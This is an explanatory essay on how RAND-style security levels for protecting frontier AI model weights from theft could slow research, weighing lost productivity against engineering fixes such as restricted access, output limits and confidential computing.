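# How Strict Model Weight Security Could Slow AI Research

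## What weight security demands of researchers

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by training the model on an enormous amount of data, and anyone who copies them can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable models keep those models' weights private. Good ordinary security will stop most criminals from stealing them. Stopping a well-funded intelligence agency takes much more: fewer people with access, fewer copies, more approvals, and computers with no internet connection.

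Those measures burden the researchers who work with the models every day. People who discuss weight security therefore often claim that the main drawback of strict protection is lost research time rather than expense, and that this is why companies hold back from it.

### What a thief gains

The main reference on weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report concentrated on weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Someone who steals them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. By the estimates RAND used, training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a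 token is about three-quarters of a word).

In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Sella Nevo, the report's first author, explained that a company selling access to its model can watch what customers do with it and cut them off. A stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines, where the company can't monitor it, and a little further training removes any refusals the developer trained in. Nevo said that whether the theft still matters after a better model comes out depends on the threat. In a contest between countries, a stolen model loses value as it ages, though it may still give the thief years of advantage. But if a model is good enough to help someone do something terrible, it remains so after better models come out.

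Weights are also large, which makes them easier to protect. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, puts a frontier model at roughly two terabytes and a useful set of algorithmic secrets, the methods and design knowledge behind a model, at about a kilobyte of text. An engineer can memorize a kilobyte of text and leave the building with it, but two terabytes have to travel over a network or on a disk, and a company can guard both.

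### One experiment, from idea to result

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher at a frontier company notices that the newest model stops too early on long programming tasks and suspects that some extra training (fine-tuning) on examples of persistent work would fix the problem.

The researcher first tries the model on a handful of tasks to check that the fault is real, then writes a script to prepare the examples, changes the training program, and brings in an open-source library or two. A colleague reviews the code. The job waits in a queue for chips on a shared cluster, then loads a copy of the weights, adjusts them, and periodically saves a new copy. After twenty minutes, it crashes on a badly formatted file. The researcher reads the error message, fixes the file and restarts the job, which finishes overnight. In the morning, the researcher runs the new model on a set of test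 tasks, reads a few dozen transcripts, and finds that the model now persists, even on impossible tasks. The next idea is to mix in examples of stopping at the right moment.

A research cycle is a single pass from an idea through code, approval, run and analysis to the next idea. Because each cycle builds on the one before, an extra hour per cycle delays the research by an hour every time, including when a run crashes. The steps need different levels of access to the weights. Trying out the model and testing the result require only inputs and outputs, but the training run requires direct weight access, meaning the ability to read the weights or run arbitrary code on them.

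The research cycle has changed since RAND wrote in 2024. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, and Anthropic judges its research significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. If coding now takes less time, any fixed wait for a signature or a file transfer presumably takes up a larger share of the cycle than in 2024.

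Four kinds of security measure touch work like this:

- Restricted access: fewer people may read the weights or run their own code on them.
- Fewer copies: the weights stay on a small number of monitored systems.
- Multi-party approval: an action goes ahead only when at least two authorised people agree.
- Isolated environments: the weights sit on computers with no connection to the internet or to ordinary company systems, and very little data may leave.

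The case for restricting access rests on arithmetic from Nevo's interview. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure of each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 0.36, so the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. The 98% is only an illustration, but the high risk comes mostly from the number of people. Dean assumed that at the end of 2024, about 1,000 employees at leading American companies could interact with weights in their daily research. A company that gave 1,000 people access would face much the same odds even if it were 99.9% sure of each one.

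### The five security levels

How strict the measures need to be depends on the thief. RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5 and defines each level by the kind of operation that a system at that level can probably withstand. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up about algorithmic secrets, reprint the definitions with the resources behind each attack:

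| Level | Attack it should stop | People | Time | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100, in various professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
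| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets are what the attacker spends on one operation, not what the defence costs. The insiders at SL3 are a special case because a disgruntled member of the research team has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but starts out with access. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind in a year, but only a handful of the SL5 kind. RAND defines an SL5 system as one that someone "could plausibly" claim would stop most attacks of the SL5 kind, which falls short of a guarantee.

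Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and the number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND places the sharpest change for researchers at SL4, where a company has to strip down every route to the weights until its staff can check what remains by hand. RAND says this takes "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency than previous levels". It based this judgement on interviews, not measurements, and the experts disagreed most about the measures that require such compromises.

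RAND was blunter about the top level: "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not believe that off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it expected that developing some of the missing pieces would require help from national security agencies. Its SL5 benchmark is also stricter for research than for serving customers. Weights that serve customers may stay connected in some form, but all other copies, including those that researchers use, must be kept on a completely isolated network, under transfer rules so tight that even approved staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room.

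Design work has progressed since 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 facility for running trained models, with one-way data links, limited connectivity and fixed software. Fixed software works for a finished model that answers the same sort of request all day, but it is poorly suited to the experiment above, in which the researcher changed the software twice in two days.

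### Where developers stand in late 2026

In May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with some still well below that, and mentioned that researchers sometimes kept weights on their own laptops (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart co-led the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. The security levels are Thiergart's personal estimate, since no company publishes its level.

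A year later, security had improved, though perhaps only slightly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, rates frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and credits Anthropic with one measure from SL4, a rule that only pre-approved programs may run. Anthropic also has an output limit, which caps how much data may leave the system that holds the weights in a given time. SL4 calls for enforcing this limit in hardware, but Anthropic enforces it in the network. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them.

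Anthropic's own account is more modest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document of that name, lists ten controls on weights, including two-party approval for access and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged accounts. The protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with newly discovered software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer currently meets that higher bar. It has excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025, when it amended a footnote in its policy. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so calling Anthropic's protections "broadly equivalent" to it may be a little generous.

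*After Mythos*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is even more pessimistic, arguing that most frontier companies remain exposed to highly capable criminals as well as to states. The incidents of 2026 give this view some support, but they need careful interpretation. In April, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview and had access to it for about two weeks. They could send it questions but did not get the weights.

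Companies' commitments for the future also fall short of SL4. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. It declines to commit to this alone, arguing that developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the earlier policy had made such measures a condition of further development, and that Anthropic has not lowered any protection already in place. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research as soon as early 2027, but its target for a broad hardening of its internal systems is 1 July 2027.

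### Three different costs

People who say that strong security is "too expensive" may mean any of three things.

Weight security requires money for guards, special hardware, security engineers and rebuilt data centres. The sums are large, but the companies that would pay them are also large. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites valuations of $380 billion for Anthropic in February 2026 and $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026.

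Building the protection also takes time. RAND warned that some of the measures might need years. Dean forecasts that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5. Research can continue during that time, but the building work draws engineers away from other projects, including other security work. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of a trial of isolated networks from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for more immediate hardening. The company added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but it did not say whether the obstacle was building them or the burden on researchers afterwards.

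The last burden is the slowdown, which is the percentage by which security measures reduce research output per unit of time while they are in force. This is the burden in dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that a team finishes 20 equally useful experiments a month without the controls and 18 with them, a slowdown of 10%. After 30 months the team is three months behind where it would have been, as if it had stopped work for three months to install the system, except that the loss keeps growing while the controls remain in force.

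Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe this continuing burden when they write that defences against sophisticated attackers often "slow development velocity". However, they are writing about algorithmic secrets, and they expect protecting these to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because secrets are spread across people, conversations and documents. If a company secures both at once, weight security will account for only part of the slowdown.

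Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its earlier targets, describes a "mock secure research environment", a small-scale copy of the company's main workflows under extreme security, meant in part to show the effect on productivity. By October 2026 the company had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test "what productivity cost they'll incur". It had put little effort into the matching physical controls, and its October update gave no figure for the lost productivity.

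## The view that lost research speed is the real barrier

According to this view, a frontier company could afford the guards, hardware and engineers that strong weight security requires, but the security would slow its researchers too much for it to keep up with competitors. The fullest account is *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an early 2025 essay by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI a few months earlier.

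Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state hackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage himself thinks companies can protect their weights, if not all their secrets, and that shared research can reduce the burden. But he calls the doomers' position reasonable and largely agrees with them about why companies hold back on security.

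### Why companies hold back

Brundage says security is a burden mainly because everything takes longer, and "not so much in terms of direct costs", although a company does have to hire some people and buy some equipment. Some employees will find it harder to contribute if fewer of them can reach the weights, and fewer people will look at each research problem if the company compartmentalises what its staff know about its models. Employees already grumble about company phones and two-factor authentication, and would presumably dislike having to leave their electronics outside the office even more.

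The delay matters because AI companies compete closely. In early 2025 Brundage judged that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. If a security measure slowed a company down by "say, 50%", or annoyed its researchers so much that they all left for a competitor down the street, he thought the company would find it "simply untenable".

The 50% figure is hypothetical. Brundage adds that most security measures have a much smaller effect, and that the serious disruption would come from adopting all of them at once. If seven measures each cut research output by 10%, and the losses multiplied, output would fall to about 48% of its old level (0.9 to the 7th power). The losses would probably overlap, though, since a researcher can wait for two signatures at once. To avoid serious disruption, Brundage says, companies tighten security bit by bit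 and do as much as they think they can tolerate, which he doesn't expect to be enough to stop a state.

He also thinks some traditional security methods would destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect. Companies can't require a security clearance of everyone, because so many of their important researchers aren't American citizens. AI research may also depend more on conversation and easy access to other people's work than looking after a decades-old nuclear weapon, which is a well-defined job. If a company leads because its staff develop ideas quickly, it could lose its whole lead by adopting a security system that stops them from doing so.

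Thiergart made a similar but narrower point in the May 2025 talk, arguing that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret American government programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" in the AI industry, that clearances take too long, and that hardly any frontier engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The talk gave no figure for the lost productivity, and the claim covers only one way of reaching SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues that came out of this work, calls for "productivity-optimised" security standards, so even people designing the strictest protection think they have to limit lost productivity.

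Compartmentalisation also mainly protects algorithmic secrets. A company that wanted to protect only its weights could probably do without most of it, so Thiergart's claim is weaker evidence about weight security than it appears.

### Where the time would go

A researcher at a company with very strict security would run into many separate frictions:

- Waiting for approval to run certain experiments, to use a new tool, or to get back into an account that the monitoring system locked by mistake.
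- Giving up some experiments altogether, because their results are too large to leave the isolated network and might contain information about the weights.
- Doing without the newest model as an assistant, or using it only under tight limits, because the company doesn't yet trust it.
- Having fewer colleagues to discuss an idea with, and seeing fewer results from other teams.
- Losing familiar software, much of which comes from volunteers and very small outfits that no security team has vetted.
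- Working among people who enjoy the job less because security rules keep interrupting them.

Some of these losses are easy to imagine but hard to count. For example, nobody records the conversations two researchers would have had if the rules had allowed them.

The limit on using the newest model probably matters much more now than in early 2025, when a researcher could do most of the job without an AI assistant. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so the limit could remove a large part of the company's working capacity. Researchers could still use older models that the company trusts more, and the loss would then depend on how much better the newest one is.

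The restrictions on software could also slow research while adding less protection than a company hoped for. RAND's SL5 benchmark accepts only software that the company develops itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. The company could have its engineers rewrite the tools its researchers depend on, but the replacements would have only a few users to find bugs, while a popular public package has thousands. The company might also need to hire more engineers for this work, and any of them could plant a flaw.

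Safety research may suffer more than research that makes models more capable. Much safety research involves experimenting on the most capable model available, for example by testing a new kind of safety training or looking for holes in the system that monitors the model. If strict security lets only a few people experiment on that model, there is no good substitute for this work.

RAND's benchmarks suggest that these frictions would arise even under good management. At SL4, a company puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals, and its security team doesn't have to compromise with other departments. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping systems running. RAND's example is a ban on connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical problem in a production system. A company that follows these rules accepts in advance that research will sometimes have to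 wait. Someone could agree with this and still think the security is worth the delays.

### How quickly a lead disappears

Simple arithmetic shows why a company with a short lead might worry. Suppose a company is six months ahead, meaning that its rival would need six months at its present pace to reach the company's current position. Security measures then slow the company's research by a fraction *s*, while the rival carries on as before. Each month the rival makes one month of progress and the company makes 1 − *s*, so the lead shrinks by *s* months every month and runs out after 6/*s* months. In general, a lead of *L* months runs out after *L*/*s* months.

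| Slowdown | A three-month lead lasts | A six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 months | 60 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |

If strict security slowed research by 50%, a company with a six-month lead would lose it within a year, which Brundage understandably calls untenable. With a 10% slowdown, the same lead would last five years, a very long time in this industry. The case for holding back on strict security therefore depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, and neither Brundage nor Thiergart gives a measurement of it.

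The calculation assumes that research continues at a steady pace. If AI doubled the speed of research at both companies, the rival could cover the same ground in three months instead of six, and the lead would run out in half the time, after 30 months at a 10% slowdown or six months at 50%. The same percentage slowdown would therefore make a company lose more of its lead each month when AI was speeding up everyone's research, which is also when the company's weights would probably be most worth stealing.

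When research slows, a company that is already behind falls further back at the same rate as a leader loses its lead. A year at a 25% slowdown would put it another three months behind.

If the rival adopts the same measures, however, both companies slow down equally and the leader keeps the same research lead. That lead grows in calendar time, because at a 50% slowdown the rival would need 12 months to do the research it used to do in six. So the arithmetic is mostly a reason not to adopt the measures alone.

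Anthropic refuses to commit to SL4 unilaterally for the same reason. As GovAI explains, the company will adopt stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a serious effort to match any competitor with more effective protections, if it can do so at a similar cost. GovAI's reviewers were unhappy about some of the changes but agreed that companies' reluctance to slow down alone is a real problem.

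The table leaves out theft. A rival that stole the leader's weights could match that model almost at once, so a leading company that refuses to slow down for security also risks losing its lead.

### Comparing the slowdown with money

Brundage's claim that the delay costs more than the security itself sounds plausible, but he doesn't put a figure on either, so the comparison is untested. Testing it would mean comparing a company's security spending, plus what SL4 or SL5 would add, with its budget for research and computing. He gives a rough sense of the scale of research spending by comparing it with the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars. In early 2025 he expected that a single training run would soon cost more than that, if it didn't already.

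A research slowdown costs more than the security measures themselves whenever the percentage slowdown is higher than security spending as a percentage of the research budget. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $10 billion a year on research and computing. A 10% slowdown would waste about $1 billion of that, so it would be the larger cost unless security cost more than $1 billion a year. A 1% slowdown would waste only $100 million, and guards, special hardware and a few hundred security engineers could well cost more.

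A rich company might also recover some of the lost speed by spending more. If research output rose in proportion to spending, the company could make up for a 10% slowdown by raising its research budget by about 11%, and for a 50% slowdown by doubling it. In practice it would probably have to spend more, since twice as many researchers and chips rarely produce twice as many useful results. So a company that says it can't accept slower research may partly mean that it doesn't want to pay for the extra people and chips.

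### The extreme version

The strongest form of the view is that adequate security would effectively shut a frontier developer down. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) comes close to this. Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, and his essay explains the changes, giving his own views and not the company's. The old policy, as people understood it, required protection against state-backed thieves once models reached certain capabilities. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time unless the company paused AI development, "potentially for years", or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar, for instance by releasing its models only in very limited settings.

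He also thought that if the best-resourced states made the weights a top target, the measures needed to make theft difficult would be incompatible, in the near term, with being a "high-velocity" AI company. On the most pessimistic reading, a company that adopted these measures would lose its place at the frontier to a competitor with weaker security. The company would have given up its position without making the frontier model any harder to steal.

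Karnofsky's argument mixes the time needed to build the protection with the slowdown that follows. A company could stop for two years to rebuild its systems and then work almost as fast as before, or it could finish rebuilding quickly and then work at half speed permanently. Most of what he says about pausing concerns the building time and his two-year deadline. Only his remark about "high-velocity" companies is directly about the slowdown, and he gives no percentage. He supports the remark by citing RAND's statement that SL5 wasn't possible in 2024, but RAND didn't say that about SL4.

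### What RAND's experts disagreed about

The security experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they disagreed only about details. Some SL4 and SL5 measures would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and the experts' estimates of how useful, necessary or costly each of these would be varied widely. This disagreement suggests that the lost speed is neither obviously huge nor obviously trivial.

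They disagreed in particular about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number drastically, perhaps to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The stricter group's proposal would in effect lock out most of the 1,000 or so employees in Dean's estimate. RAND thought that better interfaces to the weights could ease much of this conflict, which suggests that the slowdown is partly an engineering problem.

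Experts disagreed just as sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful for preventing theft, with little effect on legitimate work, while others said they wouldn't stop a thief and would severely harm legitimate work. Karnofsky calls Anthropic's output limit "a pretty good bet", though he accepts that people can reasonably disagree. Anthropic has kept releasing frontier models, so at least one version of the measure is compatible with fast research, but the hardware version required for SL4 may be more disruptive.

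Part of the disagreement was about how well security measures work, not about speed. At the extremes, some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Both groups have reason to reject the costly measures, the first because a company wouldn't need them and the second because they wouldn't work. An expert who dismisses a measure as too expensive may therefore mean that it costs a lot or that it achieves little. RAND's interviews show that lost productivity is at the centre of the dispute over strict security, but not that the loss would be large.

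### Whether companies exaggerate the cost

The main objection to this view is that much of the evidence comes from companies that would rather not slow down. They know best how their researchers work, but they also benefit if governments and the public believe that stronger security would be ruinous. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter was astonished that people wrote long replies to Anthropic's weaker policy without mentioning how much money its leaders stood to make when the company went public. The comment was about the policy as a whole, but the same suspicion applies to claims about how much security would slow research.

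Karnofsky's essay gives some support to this worry. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models hadn't crossed them, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. If the prospect of a slowdown can put pressure on judgements about what a model can do, it can presumably also affect judgements about how much a rule would slow research.

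One reply is that people with no obvious reason to exaggerate say the same thing. Thiergart is trying to make SL5 possible and would have an easier job if companies thought it would barely slow research. Brundage had left OpenAI and wanted stronger protection. RAND's evidence is more mixed, since 14 of its 32 interviewees worked at frontier AI companies and another four used to. RAND doesn't say who took which side in the disagreements it describes, so readers can't check whether company staff gave the highest estimates of the slowdown.

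Another reply is that companies would underinvest in security even if they were honest about how much it slows research. In *Why Security Comes First*, written shortly before the second Trump administration took office, Brundage pointed out that a company pays for most of its own security, while the harm from a theft falls largely on other people, perhaps on the whole world. The company might never discover the theft, and if it did, the public might never hear about it. Suppose a measure costs a company $1 billion a year in lost research and prevents $5 billion a year in expected harm, but only $500 million of that harm would fall on the company. Even without exaggerating the lost research, the company will turn the measure down because it would lose twice as much as it saved.

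This second reply defends the companies' honesty but weakens the original view. If companies hold back because they ignore most of the harm from theft, even a modest slowdown would put them off, and they would behave in much the same way whether it was 5% or 50%. Their reluctance is therefore very weak evidence of how large the slowdown really is. A published result from Anthropic's trials of prototype secure environments would be much better evidence.

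## The view that most of the slowdown can be engineered away

Brundage agrees that strict security slows research, but thinks better engineering could remove much of the delay. The argument is that people who use a model almost always need only its answers, which are tiny compared with the few terabytes of weights. A company could therefore lock the weights inside a data centre and let questions and answers through a low-bandwidth, closely monitored connection. Most employees would work much as before, and a thief who broke in would struggle to get the weights out.

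Brundage expects some cost to remain however good the engineering gets. The optimistic view is that companies could live with what remains.

### Why the size of the weights helps

Suppose 1,000 researchers each need to take a megabyte of text, about two novels' worth, out of the protected system every day. Together they need one gigabyte a day. If the company capped the connection at that amount, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to remove two terabytes. The researchers would also notice that they could no longer get their own work out.

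AI agents make it harder to keep a tight cap on outgoing data. If a company's agents wrote ten billion tokens a day, they would produce roughly 40 gigabytes of text, and a cap high enough to let all of it out would also let out two terabytes in 50 days. The company could keep the cap low by keeping the agents and the files they work on inside the isolated network. But then the researchers who supervise the agents would have to work there too, and isolation would slow their work.

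Instead of stealing the weights, a thief can also train another model on the original model's answers, which is called distillation. Brundage admits that distillation is hard to prevent without making the product less useful, but thinks people sometimes overstate how well it works. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which DeepSeek may have partly distilled from an OpenAI model, still scored below OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks.

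### Working without direct access

Brundage says that "almost all uses of AI", even by researchers at the companies, don't require direct access to the weights. Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already send prompts to the companies' models over the internet, and can sometimes fine-tune a model, without receiving the weights.

A company could offer its own researchers a more powerful version of the same service. In the experiment on long programming tasks described earlier, the researcher would submit the training examples and a few settings, and the service would load the weights, run the training and store the new copy inside the protected system. However, the researcher also changed the training program, and a service that ran any program a researcher submitted would in effect give researchers direct access to the weights.

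The phrase "almost all uses" also counts every use equally, and Brundage gives no figures. If 10% of experiments needed direct access and took twice as long under strict security, while the rest were unaffected, research output would fall by about 9%. If 40% needed it, output would fall by about 29%. Both figures assume that all experiments are equally useful and would take the same time without strict security. The optimistic view therefore holds only if few experiments need direct access or the delay for those experiments is short.

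Brundage's main precedent is the protection of cryptographic root keys. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, rely on a few secret keys at the top of a chain of trust. A stolen root key could be worth billions of dollars, yet the authorities routinely keep theirs safe while people all over the world depend on them to shop and send email. Those people don't need access to the key because they use signatures that trace back to it.

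The root-key comparison shows that billions of people can safely depend on a secret they never see. It fits a finished model that answers questions, but it is little help in judging how quickly researchers could work on a model under development. A root key is used only for signing, and its owner can leave it unchanged in a vault for years. Researchers change a model's weights every day, and each training run creates new copies that need the same protection. Some researchers also study the numbers inside the model while it runs. Thiergart and colleagues list training, fine-tuning and this kind of study, called mechanistic interpretability, among the jobs that need direct weight access, so they place the systems that do them in the weight enclave, the innermost isolated network.

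### Leaving the secrets less protected

A company that protects only its weights can let its researchers keep talking to each other. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets, which are much easier to carry away than weights, would cost too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a separate five-level scale for secrets, and say a company could reasonably protect its weights to SL4 and its secrets only to level 2.

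They illustrate the difference with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe that trains models with much less computing power, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

| Protection for secrets | How Dr. Chen gets an answer |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | Chen opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| Level 2 | Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
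| Level 3 | Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary without the details and sends it over a logged channel, which raises an alert because the two teams have never shared anything before |
| Level 4 | Two authorised people approve the summary, which carries a hidden marker, and Chen's computer tracks every document based on it |
| Level 5 | Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on the question; two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it travels on a removable drive under a two-person rule |

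The scenario gives no times, but a question that takes minutes at level 1 could plausibly take days at level 5. Chen would probably also stop asking questions that didn't seem worth the trouble. Under weights-only protection, the company could leave this exchange at level 1 or 2 while protecting the weights much more strictly.

The rules for secrets also affect researchers' private lives. At level 4, staff need approval for foreign travel, must report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and go through screening when they leave a secure workspace. At level 5, they can't work on the secrets from home, and the company might require them to live on site. Nobody can have access to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, which is a problem in a field where good ideas often come from combining several lines of work. The experts who thought such strong protection necessary did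 not generally dispute that it would be very burdensome.

Leaving secrets less protected therefore probably saves a lot, but it also helps thieves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date could steal the current ones and need only an eighth as much computing power. The rival would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model, so Brundage thinks the weights are the better thing to guard.

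The most detailed SL5 design, by Thiergart and colleagues, would achieve only part of the saving from securing the weights alone. It would also protect the most important research and software, the data that goes into the models, and the answers that come out. The strictest rules would apply only to the weights, but the rest of the work would be on an isolated network too.

### Encrypting weights while chips use them

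A computer can encrypt a file in storage or in transit, but normally has to decrypt it in memory to work on it. An administrator, or a hacker with the same access, can read it there. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the data encrypted except inside protected chips. The hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded, which the owner can check before releasing the decryption key. A company could then let staff maintain its machines without trusting all of them with the weights, and researchers would have little extra work.

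In early 2025, Brundage wrote that the available versions couldn't handle production-size models and that nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers. Later measurements suggest that speed, at least, has become much less of a problem. Chrapek (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that protection reduced the tokens per second that Nvidia's H100 chips could produce by 4–8%, with smaller losses when the chips handled more requests at once or longer inputs.

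Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the newer B200 chip. They ran each job twice on the same machine, once with the protection on and once with it off:

| Job | B200 chips | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model, well configured | 4 | About 1.5% less output |
| Running the same model, well configured | 8 | About 3% less output |
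| Running an 8-billion-parameter model on unmodified software | 1 | 34–39% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| Training a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of itself at a time | 8 | 11% more time per step |
| Training the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time per step |

The unmodified software was slow because the chip sat idle while each new token went back to the main processor. After engineers moved this transfer into the background, the slowdown on one chip fell below 1% in most tests, though these tests used a different model. The slowdown in training is harder to remove because it comes from encrypting the traffic between chips.

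An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), found far worse results for training. On four protected chips, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average. GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards, trained 41.6 times more slowly, and tuning reduced that to about three times. The system had to encrypt and check many small messages, and the overhead grew with the number of chips. The B200 can encrypt its direct links to other chips, which probably explains much of the improvement, but the studies also used different models and software.

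Slower chips also do not always slow research by the same amount. If each step took 13% longer, a ten-hour training job would take about 11 hours and 20 minutes. A researcher who had gone home for the night might not notice, but an AI agent waiting to start the next experiment would lose the full 80 minutes. The company could make up for much of the loss by buying about 13% more chips, if it could get enough of them.

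Other effects would bother some researchers more. The protection disables the tools engineers use to time each operation inside the chip, because a thief could learn from the same timings. Engineers trying to make training faster would therefore have less information to work with. Copying data onto a chip is also about 15 times slower. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, filling a B200's memory would take nearly a minute instead of about four seconds. This hardly matters for a model that runs for weeks, but it would frustrate someone who switches models throughout the day. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also cites earlier tests in which protection made switching models slower.

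The B200 figures can't be applied directly to frontier training, which uses thousands of chips across many machines. Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine, and they note that the protection blocks the usual fast route between machines. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in this technology, and they measured its speed without testing whether it would stop a thief. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips fall short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, some of the protection depends on the main processor, and manufacturers don't promise that the protection will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to press manufacturers for them now.

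### Sharing the work and protecting fewer models

Brundage also proposes that governments and philanthropists pay for open-source software that lets a company's employees run and fine-tune models without being able to take them. It would come with worked examples, such as how to secure the weights of Meta's Llama on ordinary AI chips. Each company would still have to adapt the software to its own systems. Starting from shared code would mainly save money and development time. Research would speed up only if the shared tools were also easier to use, as with single sign-on, which improved security and saved people from typing a dozen passwords.

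A company can also apply the strictest rules to only a few models. Brundage doesn't want every AI system to be tightly secured. Thiergart and colleagues limit the weight enclave to "covered models", which each company selects by setting capability thresholds. Researchers could still test many ideas on smaller models outside the enclave.

Protecting only the most capable model would have saved more time when people did most of the research themselves. Thiergart and colleagues design SL5 mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research, where that model does much of the work, so the rules would still affect nearly every project. The draft standard deals with this by letting AI models run their experiments outside the weight enclave but inside the larger isolated network.

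### Waiting until the protection is needed

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to prepare for SL5 without working under it yet. Its draft standard sets a goal that companies can turn SL5 on within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, also from the Task Force, gives three to six months. Companies would start early on buildings, special hardware and staff vetting, because these take years, and would put off the rules that slow researchers down.

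A company could avoid much of the slowdown by delaying SL5. If SL5 slowed research by 25%, a company that worked under it for three years would lose nine months of progress, while one that turned it on only for the final year would lose three.

However, a company has to anticipate the danger at least six months ahead, and turning on SL5 can't recover weights already stolen. The option may also come too late. The Task Force aims to have it ready by 2028 or 2029, but expects that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Anthropic thinks its own systems could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027.

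### Cheaper proofs that software is safe

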